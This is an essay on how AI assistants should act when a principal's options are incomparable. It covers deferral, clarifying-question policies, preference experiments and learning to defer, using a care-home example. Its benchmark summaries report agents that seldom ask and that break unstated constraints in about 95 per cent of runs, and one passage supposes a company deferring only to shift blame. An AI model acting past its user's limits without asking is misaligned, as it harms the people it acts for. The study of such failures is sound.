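Chang gives some support for this claim in her interview with Cherwell. She compares AI to well-meaning parents who tell their child which career to follow and whom to marry. Their choices may be good, but a child who always follows them becomes the person her parents wanted. The child doesn't have to commit to anything, but Chang says that just drifting "would be a shame". The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages, because those choices shape a person's life. It is less persuasive for choosing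 a father's care home, and hardly persuasive for choosing a delivery route.

Some people may also be relieved to hand over a grave choice. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome the responsibility gaps that autonomous machines create. The daughter might prefer not to be the person who chose the home with worse nursing.

Wang criticises Chang for not explaining why machines must recognise hard choices. Ordinary software has made decisions for people for decades without doing so, and people don't seem to mind. Chang could reply that ordinary software usually makes narrower decisions under closer supervision, a difference Wang acknowledges. In her 2021 article, Chang also hopes for AI that respects parity, because people could then safely delegate many decisions to it. In Wang's self-driving car example, she can treat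 safety as an outside reason for the car not to halt.

He also complains that Chang doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and that Goodman, writing before ChatGPT, covers only supervised and reinforcement learning. A language model can say that a choice is hard and explain why. Chang and Goodman could answer that saying so isn't enough. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study led by Sarah Hubbard in which models expressed anguish over moral dilemmas but decided them uniformly. This gives their answer some support, though a person with a settled commitment might also feel torn and decide the same way every time.

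A further criticism is that Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, while no existing AI responds to reasons. A self-driving system may always avoid a route with a 50 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, but on Wang's view it is only following a ranking. Chang can accept this, because the reasons in her theory belong to the head, and the recruitment system only has to detect when those reasons don't settle the choice. If machines can't respond to reasons, that also supports her claim that they can't create them.

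### The Parity Model project

Wang's remaining complaint is that Chang and Goodman offer no constructive proposal. Chang is now working on one. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, with a grant from the British research funder UKRI. For the part of the project on recruitment, the team wants a rule-based system that applies evaluative criteria to candidates and flags hard choices for the hiring committee. The committee would then clarify which values matter most, and its answer would shape both the appointment and how the algorithm works in future.

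The team is also developing an app based on large language models. A user describes a choice, and the app assesses whether it is hard, takes her through the values involved and prompts her to make commitments that could settle it.

The team planned a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. By early October 2026 it did not appear to have published any results, so there is no evidence yet that either tool can identify options on a par or that people commit when a tool prompts them. If the app suggests possible commitments, a user may adopt whichever one has the most attractive wording, much like the child who follows her parents' advice. The team could test for this by rewording the suggestions and checking whether users still make the same commitment.

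## Whether deferral only hands the problem back

Some people will be unable to commit however the system prompts them. Suppose the assistant has learned the daughter's values perfectly and can't rank homes A and B because she can't rank them either. It sends her both sets of scores and asks her to choose. She considers the same homes with the same values and still can't choose. According to the hand-back objection, deferring has passed the problem from the system to the principal without solving it, and the family has lost a day.

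The objection's premises are that the system's preferences are incomplete because they copy the principal's, and that deferring is useful only if the principal can do something the system can't. If people could nearly always rank their options, a faithful copy of their preferences would have few gaps, and the objection would rarely apply.

### Experiments on people who can't choose

A forced choice doesn't show whether the person had a preference, so experimenters have to let people avoid choosing and then rule out indifference as their reason.

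In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants commit immediately to a lottery or a sum of cash, each with a small bonus, or give up the bonus and keep both options open for a week. By the small-improvement test, someone who found the lottery and the cash equally good should have committed to one of them to get the bonus. They concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete", although some participants may have postponed simply because they like to keep their options open.

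In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) had one group pick a real headset from each of 26 menus of two to five models. A second group could instead answer "I'm not choosing now", which would cost them 50p or £1 if they won a headset from that menu. About a third of the second group postponed at least once. Of everyone who could postpone, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves in the choices they did make, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose. The *Supplement to "Choice, deferral, and consistency"* (2022) reports a slightly wider gap, 72 against 56 per cent, when most of the people excluded from the main analysis are put back.

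People who postpone make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. The difference between the groups was much smaller on a measure that corrects for this (0.61 and 0.57). The effect of forcing a choice was clearest among people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 78 per cent were consistent when they could postpone and 47 per cent when they couldn't. Forcing a choice made almost no difference for decisive people.

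Someone who is indifferent has no reason to pay for a delay. But people also postpone for reasons unrelated to comparing options. In the first of the two headset experiments, 58 of the 147 people who were allowed to postpone did so at least once when the menu contained only one headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left those 58 out of the main analysis and accept that postponing alone can't show that someone's preferences are incomplete.

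Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, counted how often people left a choice to chance. Participants chose 21 times between two urns of red and black balls and could win €15 by drawing their colour. They knew the mixture in one urn, which changed by five balls with each choice, but not the mixture in the other. They could also say they were indifferent and let a random device choose. Anyone who acts as if the unknown urn has a single probability of winning should be indifferent at one mixture at most, but 17 of the 35 people in the analysis left the choice to chance at least twice. When a guaranteed €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, 90 per cent of a new group left the choice to chance at most once, which suggests that carelessness didn't cause the earlier result.

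Some of these people may have enjoyed leaving the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tested this with a further task. Of the people who had repeatedly left the choice to chance, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked randomising, and the rest in ways that fitted both explanations. If the samples are comparable, about a quarter of all participants showed clear evidence of gaps in their preferences. Even those gaps concerned the odds, and looking inside the urn would have closed them, whereas the hand-back objection depends on gaps that facts can't close.

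*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) provides better evidence of such gaps. Its 639 participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm learned from each person's answers, ignoring the "don't know" ones, and then chose a gamble on that person's behalf, much as an AI assistant might. Thirty-nine per cent of participants said at least once that they didn't know, but such answers made up only about 3 per cent of the total.

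Several results suggest that "I don't know" didn't mean "equally good":

- When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent of people ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know.
- The gambles that people couldn't rank had payoffs further apart than the gambles they ranked equal.
- Of those who ever gave the answer, 75 per cent explained that they hadn't known which gamble they preferred.
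- In a separate group of 200, 36 per cent said they didn't know when the gambles contained two different hidden amounts, but only 3 per cent did when both contained the same hidden amount.

The result about hidden amounts shows that people also give the same answer when they lack information, so Nielsen and Rigotti checked whether uncertainty about the word of the day explained the main result. Among people who were sure of their estimate of the odds, 36 per cent still reported a gap. When the researchers told new participants the exact odds, 37 per cent reported one. Most of the gaps seem to come from people's attitudes to risk, which more information about the dictionary would not settle.

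Participants also answered the same questions without the options of "the same" and "I don't know". They reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret reversals as signs of gaps that people don't notice. 95 per cent of participants had at least one reversal, but occasional mistakes could produce a similar figure. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of accidentally reversing each of 45 answers would have a 90 per cent chance of reversing at least one. Better evidence for the interpretation is that reversals were most common on the questions that other participants said they couldn't answer.

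Real indifference seems to be common too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose more than one gift-card bundle from a menu. The choices of 100 of them roughly fitted a complete ranking, and 83 per cent of those rankings treated at least two bundles as equally good. But the analysis assumes complete preferences, and someone who couldn't rank two bundles might also have chosen both.

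So some people have gaps that information won't close, but these gaps are rare in simple comparisons. When Nielsen and Rigotti made some of the gambles more obscure, the share of people who reported a gap rose to 76 per cent, though much of that increase probably came from confusion. None of the experiments involved anything as serious as a father's care.

### When a person is torn

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study more serious choices and explain how a gap can arise within one person. They suppose that she has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options and some authority over what she wants, and they call this internal pluralism. When strong priorities conflict, she may be unable to give an answer she would stand behind.

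Their model keeps the evidence for each option separate. Let s⁺ be the weighted support for the first option and s⁻ the weighted support for the second. Then:

- if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, she is indifferent, because no priority has much at stake;
- if the total is high enough but |s⁺ − s⁻| is less than a fraction τ of it, she is in conflict;
- otherwise, she prefers the option with more support.

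Suppose the daughter gives closeness and care equal weight, her threshold for the total is 0.2 points, and τ is 40 per cent.

| Pair | Support for first (s⁺) | Support for second (s⁻) | Difference as share of total | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.00 | 1.50 | 14% | Conflict |
| A+ and B | 2.00 | 1.25 | 23% | Conflict |
| A+ and A | 0.25 | 0 | 100% | Prefers A+ |
| E and A | 2.50 | 0.05 | 96% | Prefers E |
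| A and a copy with a care score of 4.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 100% | Indifferent |

The 40 per cent threshold was chosen to match the daughter's range of weightings, which runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The difference reaches 40 per cent of the total when one side has 7/3 times as much support as the other, and 7/3 is also the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3. The model therefore flags exactly the same homes as her range does, except in pairs where too little is at stake. It adds a separate state for trivial differences, which would otherwise count as preferences or conflicts.

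For evidence that people experience such conflicts, Flanigan and Si analysed transcripts of 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney. Each participant talked through three comparisons. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs in two or more comparisons. One had to choose between a patient who would live another 10 years and had a dependent and a patient who would live another 20 and had none, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The counts are generous because they include hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, but the participant quoted here does not sound indifferent.

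Flanigan and Si argue that forcing an answer makes it seem more authoritative than it is, since a conflicted person's choice looks the same as a real endorsement. If the daughter says "A" only because the assistant insists, the assistant has an instruction it can follow but not her judgment that A is better. This supports the hand-back objection, because pressing her further won't produce that judgment.

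Their paper also suggests two ways going back to the person can help. One is to let her say she is torn. In simulations with 40 artificial sets of priorities, reports of conflict or indifference considerably reduced the number of questions a system needed to learn those priorities. Such a report is informative because it shows the support on each side is roughly balanced. No human took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably real people would report conflict.

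The other way is to ask a broader question. Some priorities apply to a whole series of decisions and don't settle any single one. For example, a person has two benefits to hand out and wants a relative and a stranger to get one each, though she also very slightly favours her family. If she is asked about each benefit separately, equality doesn't determine who should get it, because that depends on who gets the other one, so her slight preference for family decides both answers. A system that learned only from those answers would give her relative both benefits, which is nearly the worst outcome by her own standards.

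The headteacher choosing between Nadia and Owen could be in a similar position. She may be unable to say which is the better appointment, because that depends on whom she hires next, yet be quite sure that she wants one inspiring teacher and one dependable one. If the recruitment system asks only about these two candidates, it hands back a question she can't answer, but she can answer one about the staff as a whole.

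### What the principal can do that the system can't

The most obvious reply to the objection is that the gap may exist only for the system. In the earlier example, the assistant estimated only a 30 per cent chance that the homes were incomparable for the daughter. If that estimate is right, she could probably answer the question in seven cases out of ten.

Even when her existing values don't settle the choice, she can do more than consult them. She may be able to commit to one of the homes, as Chang believes, or at least come to care more about visits than about nursing. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent during the session without receiving new information. Perhaps they were working out what they wanted, though deciding about a headset is a smaller matter than choosing a home.

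She can also change her circumstances. If she arranges to leave work early on Wednesdays, the drive to home B may matter less to her. An assistant can suggest this, but it can't make that decision for her. These replies undermine the premise that the principal has nothing to add, though they don't guarantee that any particular principal will add something.

### The right to decide, even by tossing a coin

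Another reply is that the decision may be hers to make, whether or not she reaches a judgment. A patient can refuse an operation even when the surgeon is right that it would help. On this view, an AI system should sometimes defer even when it believes it knows better.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) separates instructing a system, which includes preference learning, from controlling it, which includes shutdown and handoff. The distinction is useful here because an assistant could know all the daughter's preferences and still lack the right to act on them without her.

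The argument from authority is easier to accept when the options are incomparable. An assistant that thinks it knows better than its principal may get a worse result by deferring. But when A and B are incomparable, neither is better, so deferring doesn't give up a better option. If there is time to ask and the principal wants to decide, there is little reason not to let her.

After the assistant defers to its principal, she might decide by tossing a coin. The assistant could have tossed one with the same odds, so if only outcomes count, deferring to her made no moral difference apart from the time she spent.

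There do seem to be other differences. She knows that she is leaving the choice to chance, and she has decided that this is an acceptable way to choose her father's home. If the coin picks A and she feels dread, she can still choose B. When the assistant tosses the coin and books immediately, she can't decide whether to leave the choice to chance or change her mind after seeing the result.

All of this would also apply to a human assistant. A friend who secretly tossed a coin for her would have made a decision that wasn't the friend's to make. But if she had told the assistant, "If you can't separate them, toss a coin and show me before you book", its toss would give her nearly everything that her own would. The moral difference comes from her permission and her chance to object, and depends little on who tosses the coin. This supports her right to decide, but it weakens the claim that she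 must settle every case herself, because she can also delegate.

The principal may not want to make the decision. Cettolin and Riedl suggest that people like to leave a choice to an outside device when they can't justify either option. If she replies "please just pick one", asking her again out of respect for her authority would ignore her decision to let the AI choose.

### Someone to hold to account

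Deferring also gives the decision to someone who can answer for it. If the father later asks why he is so far from his family, the daughter can explain that she visited both homes and was more worried about his nursing than about the distance. He can argue with her, and she may apologise or move him. An assistant can give a similar explanation, but it can't take responsibility for his care in the same way.

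This reply is weaker if she tossed a coin. She would have no reason to give for choosing B over A, but she could explain why she ruled out C, how carefully she looked at A and B, and why she left the choice between them to chance. The company that supplied the assistant could give much of the same account if it had kept proper records.

Accountability can also be a bad motive for deferring. A company might send hard cases to customers mainly so that it can say the customer chose. If the daughter gets two minutes, no explanation of the conflict and a button marked "Approve", the company has made her take the blame for a decision she had little control over. The reply works only if she has enough time and information to decide for herself.

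### Several principals who disagree

The objection changes when the assistant acts for a family. Suppose the daughter gives closeness a weight of 0.6 and her brother gives it 0.35. Home A is then 1.2 points ahead for her, and home B is 0.55 points ahead for him. An assistant that ranks homes only when the two agree can't rank A and B, even though each sibling's own preferences are complete.

It could average their weights, which gives 0.475 and puts A ahead by about 0.3 points. But that would settle the argument in the daughter's favour under a rule nobody agreed to. Flanigan and Si draw a related distinction between learning how one person wants to reconcile her priorities and finding a fair rule for trade-offs between people. Choosing that rule also decides how much power each person gets, so Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz's emphasis on the politics of hard choices is helpful here.

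Handing the question back to the family can therefore help even though everyone's preferences stay the same. The brother might accept A if his sister pays for extra nursing, or they might agree that whoever visits most should decide. They could also vote, and A would win by two votes to one if their mother gave closeness a weight of 0.45. With only two criteria and an odd number of voters, the majority always agrees with the person whose weight is in the middle, so votes on different pairs of homes can't contradict one another.

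Adding cost as a third criterion removes that guarantee. Suppose a new home, F, scores 3 for closeness and 5 for care, and is the cheapest, followed by A and then B. The daughter now cares almost entirely about closeness, so she ranks the homes A, B, F. Her brother cares almost entirely about nursing and ranks them B, F, A. Their mother worries about the fees and ranks them F, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to F, and F to A, so voting on pairs produces no winner even though each person has a complete ranking. The family then needs to agree on a different procedure or accept that one of them has the final say.

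The assistant also has to ask the right people. If it messages only the daughter because her number is on the account, it gives her the decision. Critch and Krueger treat delegation by several people to one system as a separate research area from delegation by one person. In the care-home case, the people consulted should surely include the father if he is able to take part.

### When the objection holds

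The objection that deferral only hands the problem back is strongest when the principal can't rank the options either, doesn't want to try, and doesn't care who picks. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a hotel for the night before an early flight. One hotel is quieter and the other has a better breakfast. She can't rank them and doesn't want to spend ten minutes trying to decide, so asking her only hands the problem back. The same is true of a more serious choice if she has already considered it and told the assistant to pick.

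The objection that deferral only hands the problem back fails when the human principal has a ranking that the system hasn't learned, when a broader question would let her answer, or when she can settle the matter by making up her mind. It also fails when she hasn't delegated her right to decide, even if she would decide by tossing a coin. And when several people have a claim, one person's inability to rank the options is no reason to keep the question from the others.

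The assistant often can't tell in advance which of these cases it faces. When the decision is as serious as a father's care, that uncertainty is a good reason to ask once, provided the places will still be free. If the daughter replies that she has thought hard about both homes and can't choose between them either, the first message has at least given her the chance to decide, but asking the same question again would only hand the problem back.

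## Using clarifying questions

The assistant could instead ask the daughter something narrower and then make the choice itself. Engineers have developed rules, known as question policies, for when a language model should ask a question and what it should ask. These policies can uncover a preference she hasn't stated, but they need changes to help if she has none.

### How a question policy works

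Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a policy for agents that run on language models. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It finds the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. It drafts a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.
4. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and how the answer would change its probabilities.
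5. It estimates how much better its best action would then be, on average, than the action from step 2. That improvement is the value of the question.
6. It subtracts a fixed cost for the user's time. If any question is still worth more than zero, it asks the best one and repeats the process with the answer. Otherwise it acts.

Suppose the assistant thinks the weight the daughter puts on closeness is 0.35, 0.5 or 0.65, with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. Home A has an expected score of 6.0 and home B 5.5, so the assistant would book A if it didn't ask anything. It is considering two questions.

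| Question | If yes (30%) | If no (70%) | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does closeness matter less to you than care? | Book B | Book A | 0.165 |
| Does closeness matter more to you than care? | Book A | Book A | 0 |

Both questions have a 30/70 split, so they remove the same amount of uncertainty about her weight. But only the question about closeness mattering less can change the booking. If she says yes, her weight is 0.35 and B is 0.55 points better. The expected gain from asking is therefore 30 per cent of 0.55, or 0.165 points. If asking a question subtracts 0.1 points, the assistant should ask this one and then book, because no further question could change its choice.

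Under a simpler policy, the model keeps asking until its stated confidence in its best action passes a threshold, such as 90 per cent. Dong and colleagues object that designers have to tune the threshold for each task, and that the policy doesn't account for how much is at stake. If the daughter has no ranking of the two homes, the assistant's confidence in either might never reach 90 per cent, so it would keep asking until something else stopped it.

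Dong and colleagues tested their policy with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease from a patient's chat history, predicting which flight a user would prefer, and shopping from a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The policy matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, it relies on the model's own probabilities, so it can be no better than the model's guesses about the user.

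### Do models ask when they should?

Many models rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each ran 100 sessions of office tasks with missing details and had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, they were on average almost halfway through their actions. An assistant helping to choose a care home for someone's father might, by that point, already have told one of the homes to expect him.

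*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or producing a sales report. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. Each model ran with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and manages its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking any constraint, including unstated ones.

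| Version of the task | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context vague | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so the last column is an estimate. For each run where an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues substituted the same system's average result on the complete version. The estimate is probably optimistic, because a real reply might not supply all the missing information.

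On the six incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in about 27 per cent of runs with one harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. The request rate varied more between harnesses than between models, so whether an assistant asks may depend heavily on the software around the model. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates on the complete versions but the lowest average rates on the incomplete ones.

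Missing constraints are the most worrying case. Agents finished 77.5 per cent of those tasks, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke a constraint in about 95 per cent of runs. Judging by the estimated gain of 3.2 points, they probably asked in only about 4 per cent of runs. The test is harsh, since an agent that hasn't been told about a restriction has little reason to ask about it. But a care-home assistant would be in the same position if nobody had told it that the father can't manage stairs.

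Asking more often doesn't help much if the questions are the wrong ones. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which some facts were known only to a simulated user. They calculated the worth of each fact as

min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true),

where an optimal plan has a loss of 0 and an impossible one has a loss of 1. The result is zero if the same plan is optimal either way. In a task about blending sweets, for example, the records had the wrong prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting either price lowered the best possible profit, but only the maltose price changed the best blend, so only that question was worth asking.

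The researchers also paired facts that mattered with similar ones that didn't. In one task, the model had to plan rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline didn't. A model that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1's deadline first.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were impossible | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told every fact |
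|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the relevant facts, but they were poor at getting them. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of similar but irrelevant ones. On a set of 17 larger tasks, this small difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per larger task but learned only 37 per cent of the relevant facts.

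These figures also roughly indicate how often models ask needlessly, though the simulated user sometimes volunteered irrelevant facts. There is otherwise less evidence about needless questions, because testing for them requires tasks where no question is necessary. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes such tasks, mixing complete shopping and household instructions with incomplete ones to see whether an agent can tell them apart.

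The driving task also shows a weakness in policies that estimate the value of each question separately. A 25-minute limit on rides did not change the best plan by itself, but it did when combined with the other hidden facts. An agent using the method from *Value of Information* would initially see no value in asking about the limit. It might discover the question's value after learning the other facts, but only if it had a reason to ask about them.

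Tang and colleagues had the user answer only questions about specific things, so "any other constraints?" got no useful reply. Without this rule, an agent could have collected every fact with one question. But a real daughter can answer an open question, and asking one may be the best way to discover a criterion that the assistant has never considered.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, advises a model facing an unclear request to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state any assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. Before a complex task with real-world consequences, the model should agree with the user on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which steps it may take, which side effects are acceptable, how to handle trade-offs between them and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI warns that users who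 repeatedly have to confirm trivial actions may start to approve everything automatically.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants the model to book a business trip to London. The model sends a single list of its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The care-home assistant could do the same at the start of its search, when the daughter would have more time to think about trade-offs.

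If a trade-off is still unclear, OpenAI wants the model to make reasonable assumptions and choose something acceptable across plausible scenarios. It isn't obvious what that means for homes A and B. Suppose the middling home D also has a free place, and "acceptable" means having the best worst-case score. The assistant would then book D, whose worst score is 5.4, compared with 5.2 for A and 4.9 for B, although D is never the best of the three.

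OpenAI has since revised the document at least twice, so some of the 2025 rules may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 update that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), another revision on 29 October reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency, and changed the advice on side effects.

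In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants its Claude models to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also wants them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and says that being unhelpful is never trivially safe.

The rule about ambiguity doesn't clearly apply to the care homes, because the daughter's request is clear and A and B are still incomparable after the assistant has understood it. Her right to decide is a better reason for Claude to ask. OpenAI's advice about trade-offs is closer to the problem, but it covers cases where "the preferred trade-off" is unclear, and the daughter may not have a preference.

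### Where the method stops

Dong and colleagues represent what the user wants as a hidden state and give each action a single numerical utility that depends on that state. If the daughter has no single weight, neither home has a single utility, so there is no highest score for step 2 of the policy to find.

Researchers often build the same assumption into their tests. In one test from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays a user who has asked an ambiguous question. Its instructions include "You know what you meant", and it must dismiss as irrelevant any question it can't answer from its background information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* removes details such as colour from a complete shopping request and reveals the original once the agent asks. These are sensible tests of whether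 an agent can find missing information, but an agent tuned on them would never meet a person who is torn, and it might learn that asking always produces the answer.

Real people are less likely than simulated users to give an agent the information it needs, even when they have it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which left out the fact in 48 per cent of its replies. A similar study could record how people reply when they can't rank the options, then test whether agents recognise such replies and stop pressing for a preference.

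### Better questions for the care homes

Asking "Which do you prefer?" assumes that the daughter has a preference. The assistant would do better to ask questions she can answer truthfully without having ranked the homes.

| Question | Possible reply | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Do these scores leave out anything important? | "His best friend lives at B." | Add the criterion and compare the homes again |
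| | "No." | Stop looking for new criteria, but not choose yet |
| Would you rule either home out? | "A. The nursing is too weak." | Remove A from the list |
| | "Both, really." | Look for a third home |
| Which trade-off would you stand behind? | "Visiting matters at least as much as the nursing." | Narrow the range of weights to 0.5–0.7, which favours A |
| | "I can't say." | Stop asking about weights |
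| May I pick one for you? | "Yes, either." | Book A or B, but no other home |
| | "No." | Leave the choice to her |

A new criterion can settle the choice, but only if it has enough weight. Suppose home A scores 2 on company for the father, and home B, where his friend lives, scores 9. If company gets at least 22 per cent of the total weight, B wins at every trade-off between closeness and care that the daughter allows. At 10 per cent, the homes are still incomparable. The assistant should therefore ask how much the friend matters, and not book B just because she mentioned him.

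Ruling out a home is probably easier than ranking two, because she can judge each home separately. It also protects her father from a bad result that an overall score might hide. If she says that any care score below 5 is unacceptable, A is ruled out no matter how nearby it is. But if she would accept either home, the assistant learns only that both are acceptable.

To answer the question about trade-offs, she has to take a position. She may be reporting a preference she already has or making the kind of commitment Chang describes, and either would justify booking A. But she may also make up a number to end the conversation. To avoid this, the assistant can describe the trade-off in terms of evenings and nurses, and tell her which home her answer implies before booking it.

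Asking for permission to pick doesn't assume any preference, but her yes covers only what she had in mind at the time. If home A fills up and a place becomes free at D, her permission doesn't extend to D. If the decision is serious, the assistant should ask this question last, because she might otherwise hand over a choice that one more fact would have settled. For the traveller who needed a hotel before an early flight, the assistant could reasonably ask nothing else.

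In one possible exchange, the assistant writes that both homes will hold a place until Friday, that A is closer and B has better nursing, and that neither is better overall given what the daughter has said so far. It asks whether the comparison leaves anything out and whether she would rule out either home. She replies, "Nothing missing, and I could live with both." The assistant then asks, "Would you accept weaker nursing if it meant seeing him three evenings a week instead of one? If you'd rather not decide, I can pick." She answers, "Yes, I would. If I'm there that often, I'll notice when something's wrong." The assistant replies that her answer favors A and asks whether to go ahead, and she agrees.

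She never had to say which home was better overall. The reason she gave, that frequent visits would partly make up for weaker nursing, was one the scores couldn't show. If she had written "I honestly can't say, you pick", the assistant could have booked either home without asking another question.

### Shortlists and framing

The daughter can only choose between the homes she sees. Song, Shahkar and colleagues model this situation mathematically in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. An algorithm ranks the options imperfectly and shows its top few to a person, who picks her favourite but can misjudge what she wants. They find that she sometimes does better with an algorithm whose preferences differ from hers, because its mistakes about poor options can make the good ones easier to recognise.

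In the care home example, suppose the daughter has a hidden weight of 0.6, so that A scores 6.4, the badly run home C scores 5.8 and B scores 5.2. Suppose her estimate of the gap between two homes has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. An assistant that ranks the homes correctly will show her A and C, and she will choose A about 77 per cent of the time. An assistant that mistakenly ranks B above C will show her A and B, and because the gap is larger, she will choose A about 93 per cent of the time. The expected score of the home she chooses therefore rises slightly, from 6.26 to 6.32.

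This isn't a reason to build inaccurate assistants. Song and colleagues also show that there may be no algorithm that benefits every type of user, and that finding the algorithm with the highest average benefit is computationally hard. Their result depends on the person having a best option that she might fail to recognise. If A and B are incomparable for the daughter, neither is the best option that a good shortlist should help her find.

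In that case, the shortlist can decide the outcome. If the assistant shows her only A and C, she will choose A, since A beats C at every weight she allows. If it shows her only B and a home that is further away and worse run, she will choose B. Either choice would fit her values, and she might feel that she had made the decision, but the assistant would have made it by leaving out B in the first case or A in the second. It should include every available home that it can't rule out on her values, and briefly say which ones it removed and why. That could mean including D, since she may like a compromise that never scores highest.

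The wording of the message and the order of the options may also affect the choice, especially for someone with no settled preference. Order may explain some of the inconsistent answers in the survey by Mitic and colleagues. The assistant could truthfully write "A is half an hour closer" or "B has much better nursing", but each draws attention to a different criterion. "Shall I book A?" probably also makes her more likely to choose A than "A or B?" would, because she has to object to get B.

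No wording is perfectly neutral, but the assistant can describe both differences in the same message and in equal detail, and avoid recommending either home without a basis. It can also vary which home comes first from one principal to the next, so that the order doesn't consistently steer business to one home. For a decision this serious, it could show her the homes in the opposite order before the booking is final. If her answer changes, she may not have settled on either home yet.

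## Using learning to defer

A placement service that ran the assistant for thousands of families could use its record of earlier cases to train a system to recognise which cases it should hand to a person. This method is called learning to defer. The person then makes the decision, rather than only answering a clarifying question.

### How the method works

The method combines a model that predicts the correct answer, a human expert who could answer instead, and a rule that decides which of them handles each case. Engineers train the model and the rule together on past cases. Each case records the facts x, the expert's answer m, and the correct answer y, called the label.

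In an older method, rejection learning, a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low, and each refusal carries the same fixed penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) replaced this with a penalty based on the errors the expert would make on that case. In the paper's example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and has low confidence on those cases. Rejection learning would pass them to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

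Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, express the goal as a loss, the average cost of the whole system's decisions. If each error costs 1 and consulting the expert costs c(x), the loss is

L = E[1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) × 1{r(x) = 1}],

where h(x) is the model's answer, r(x) = 1 means that the case goes to the expert, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ideal rule is to defer when

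Pr(expert is right | x) − c(x) ≥ Pr(model is right | x).

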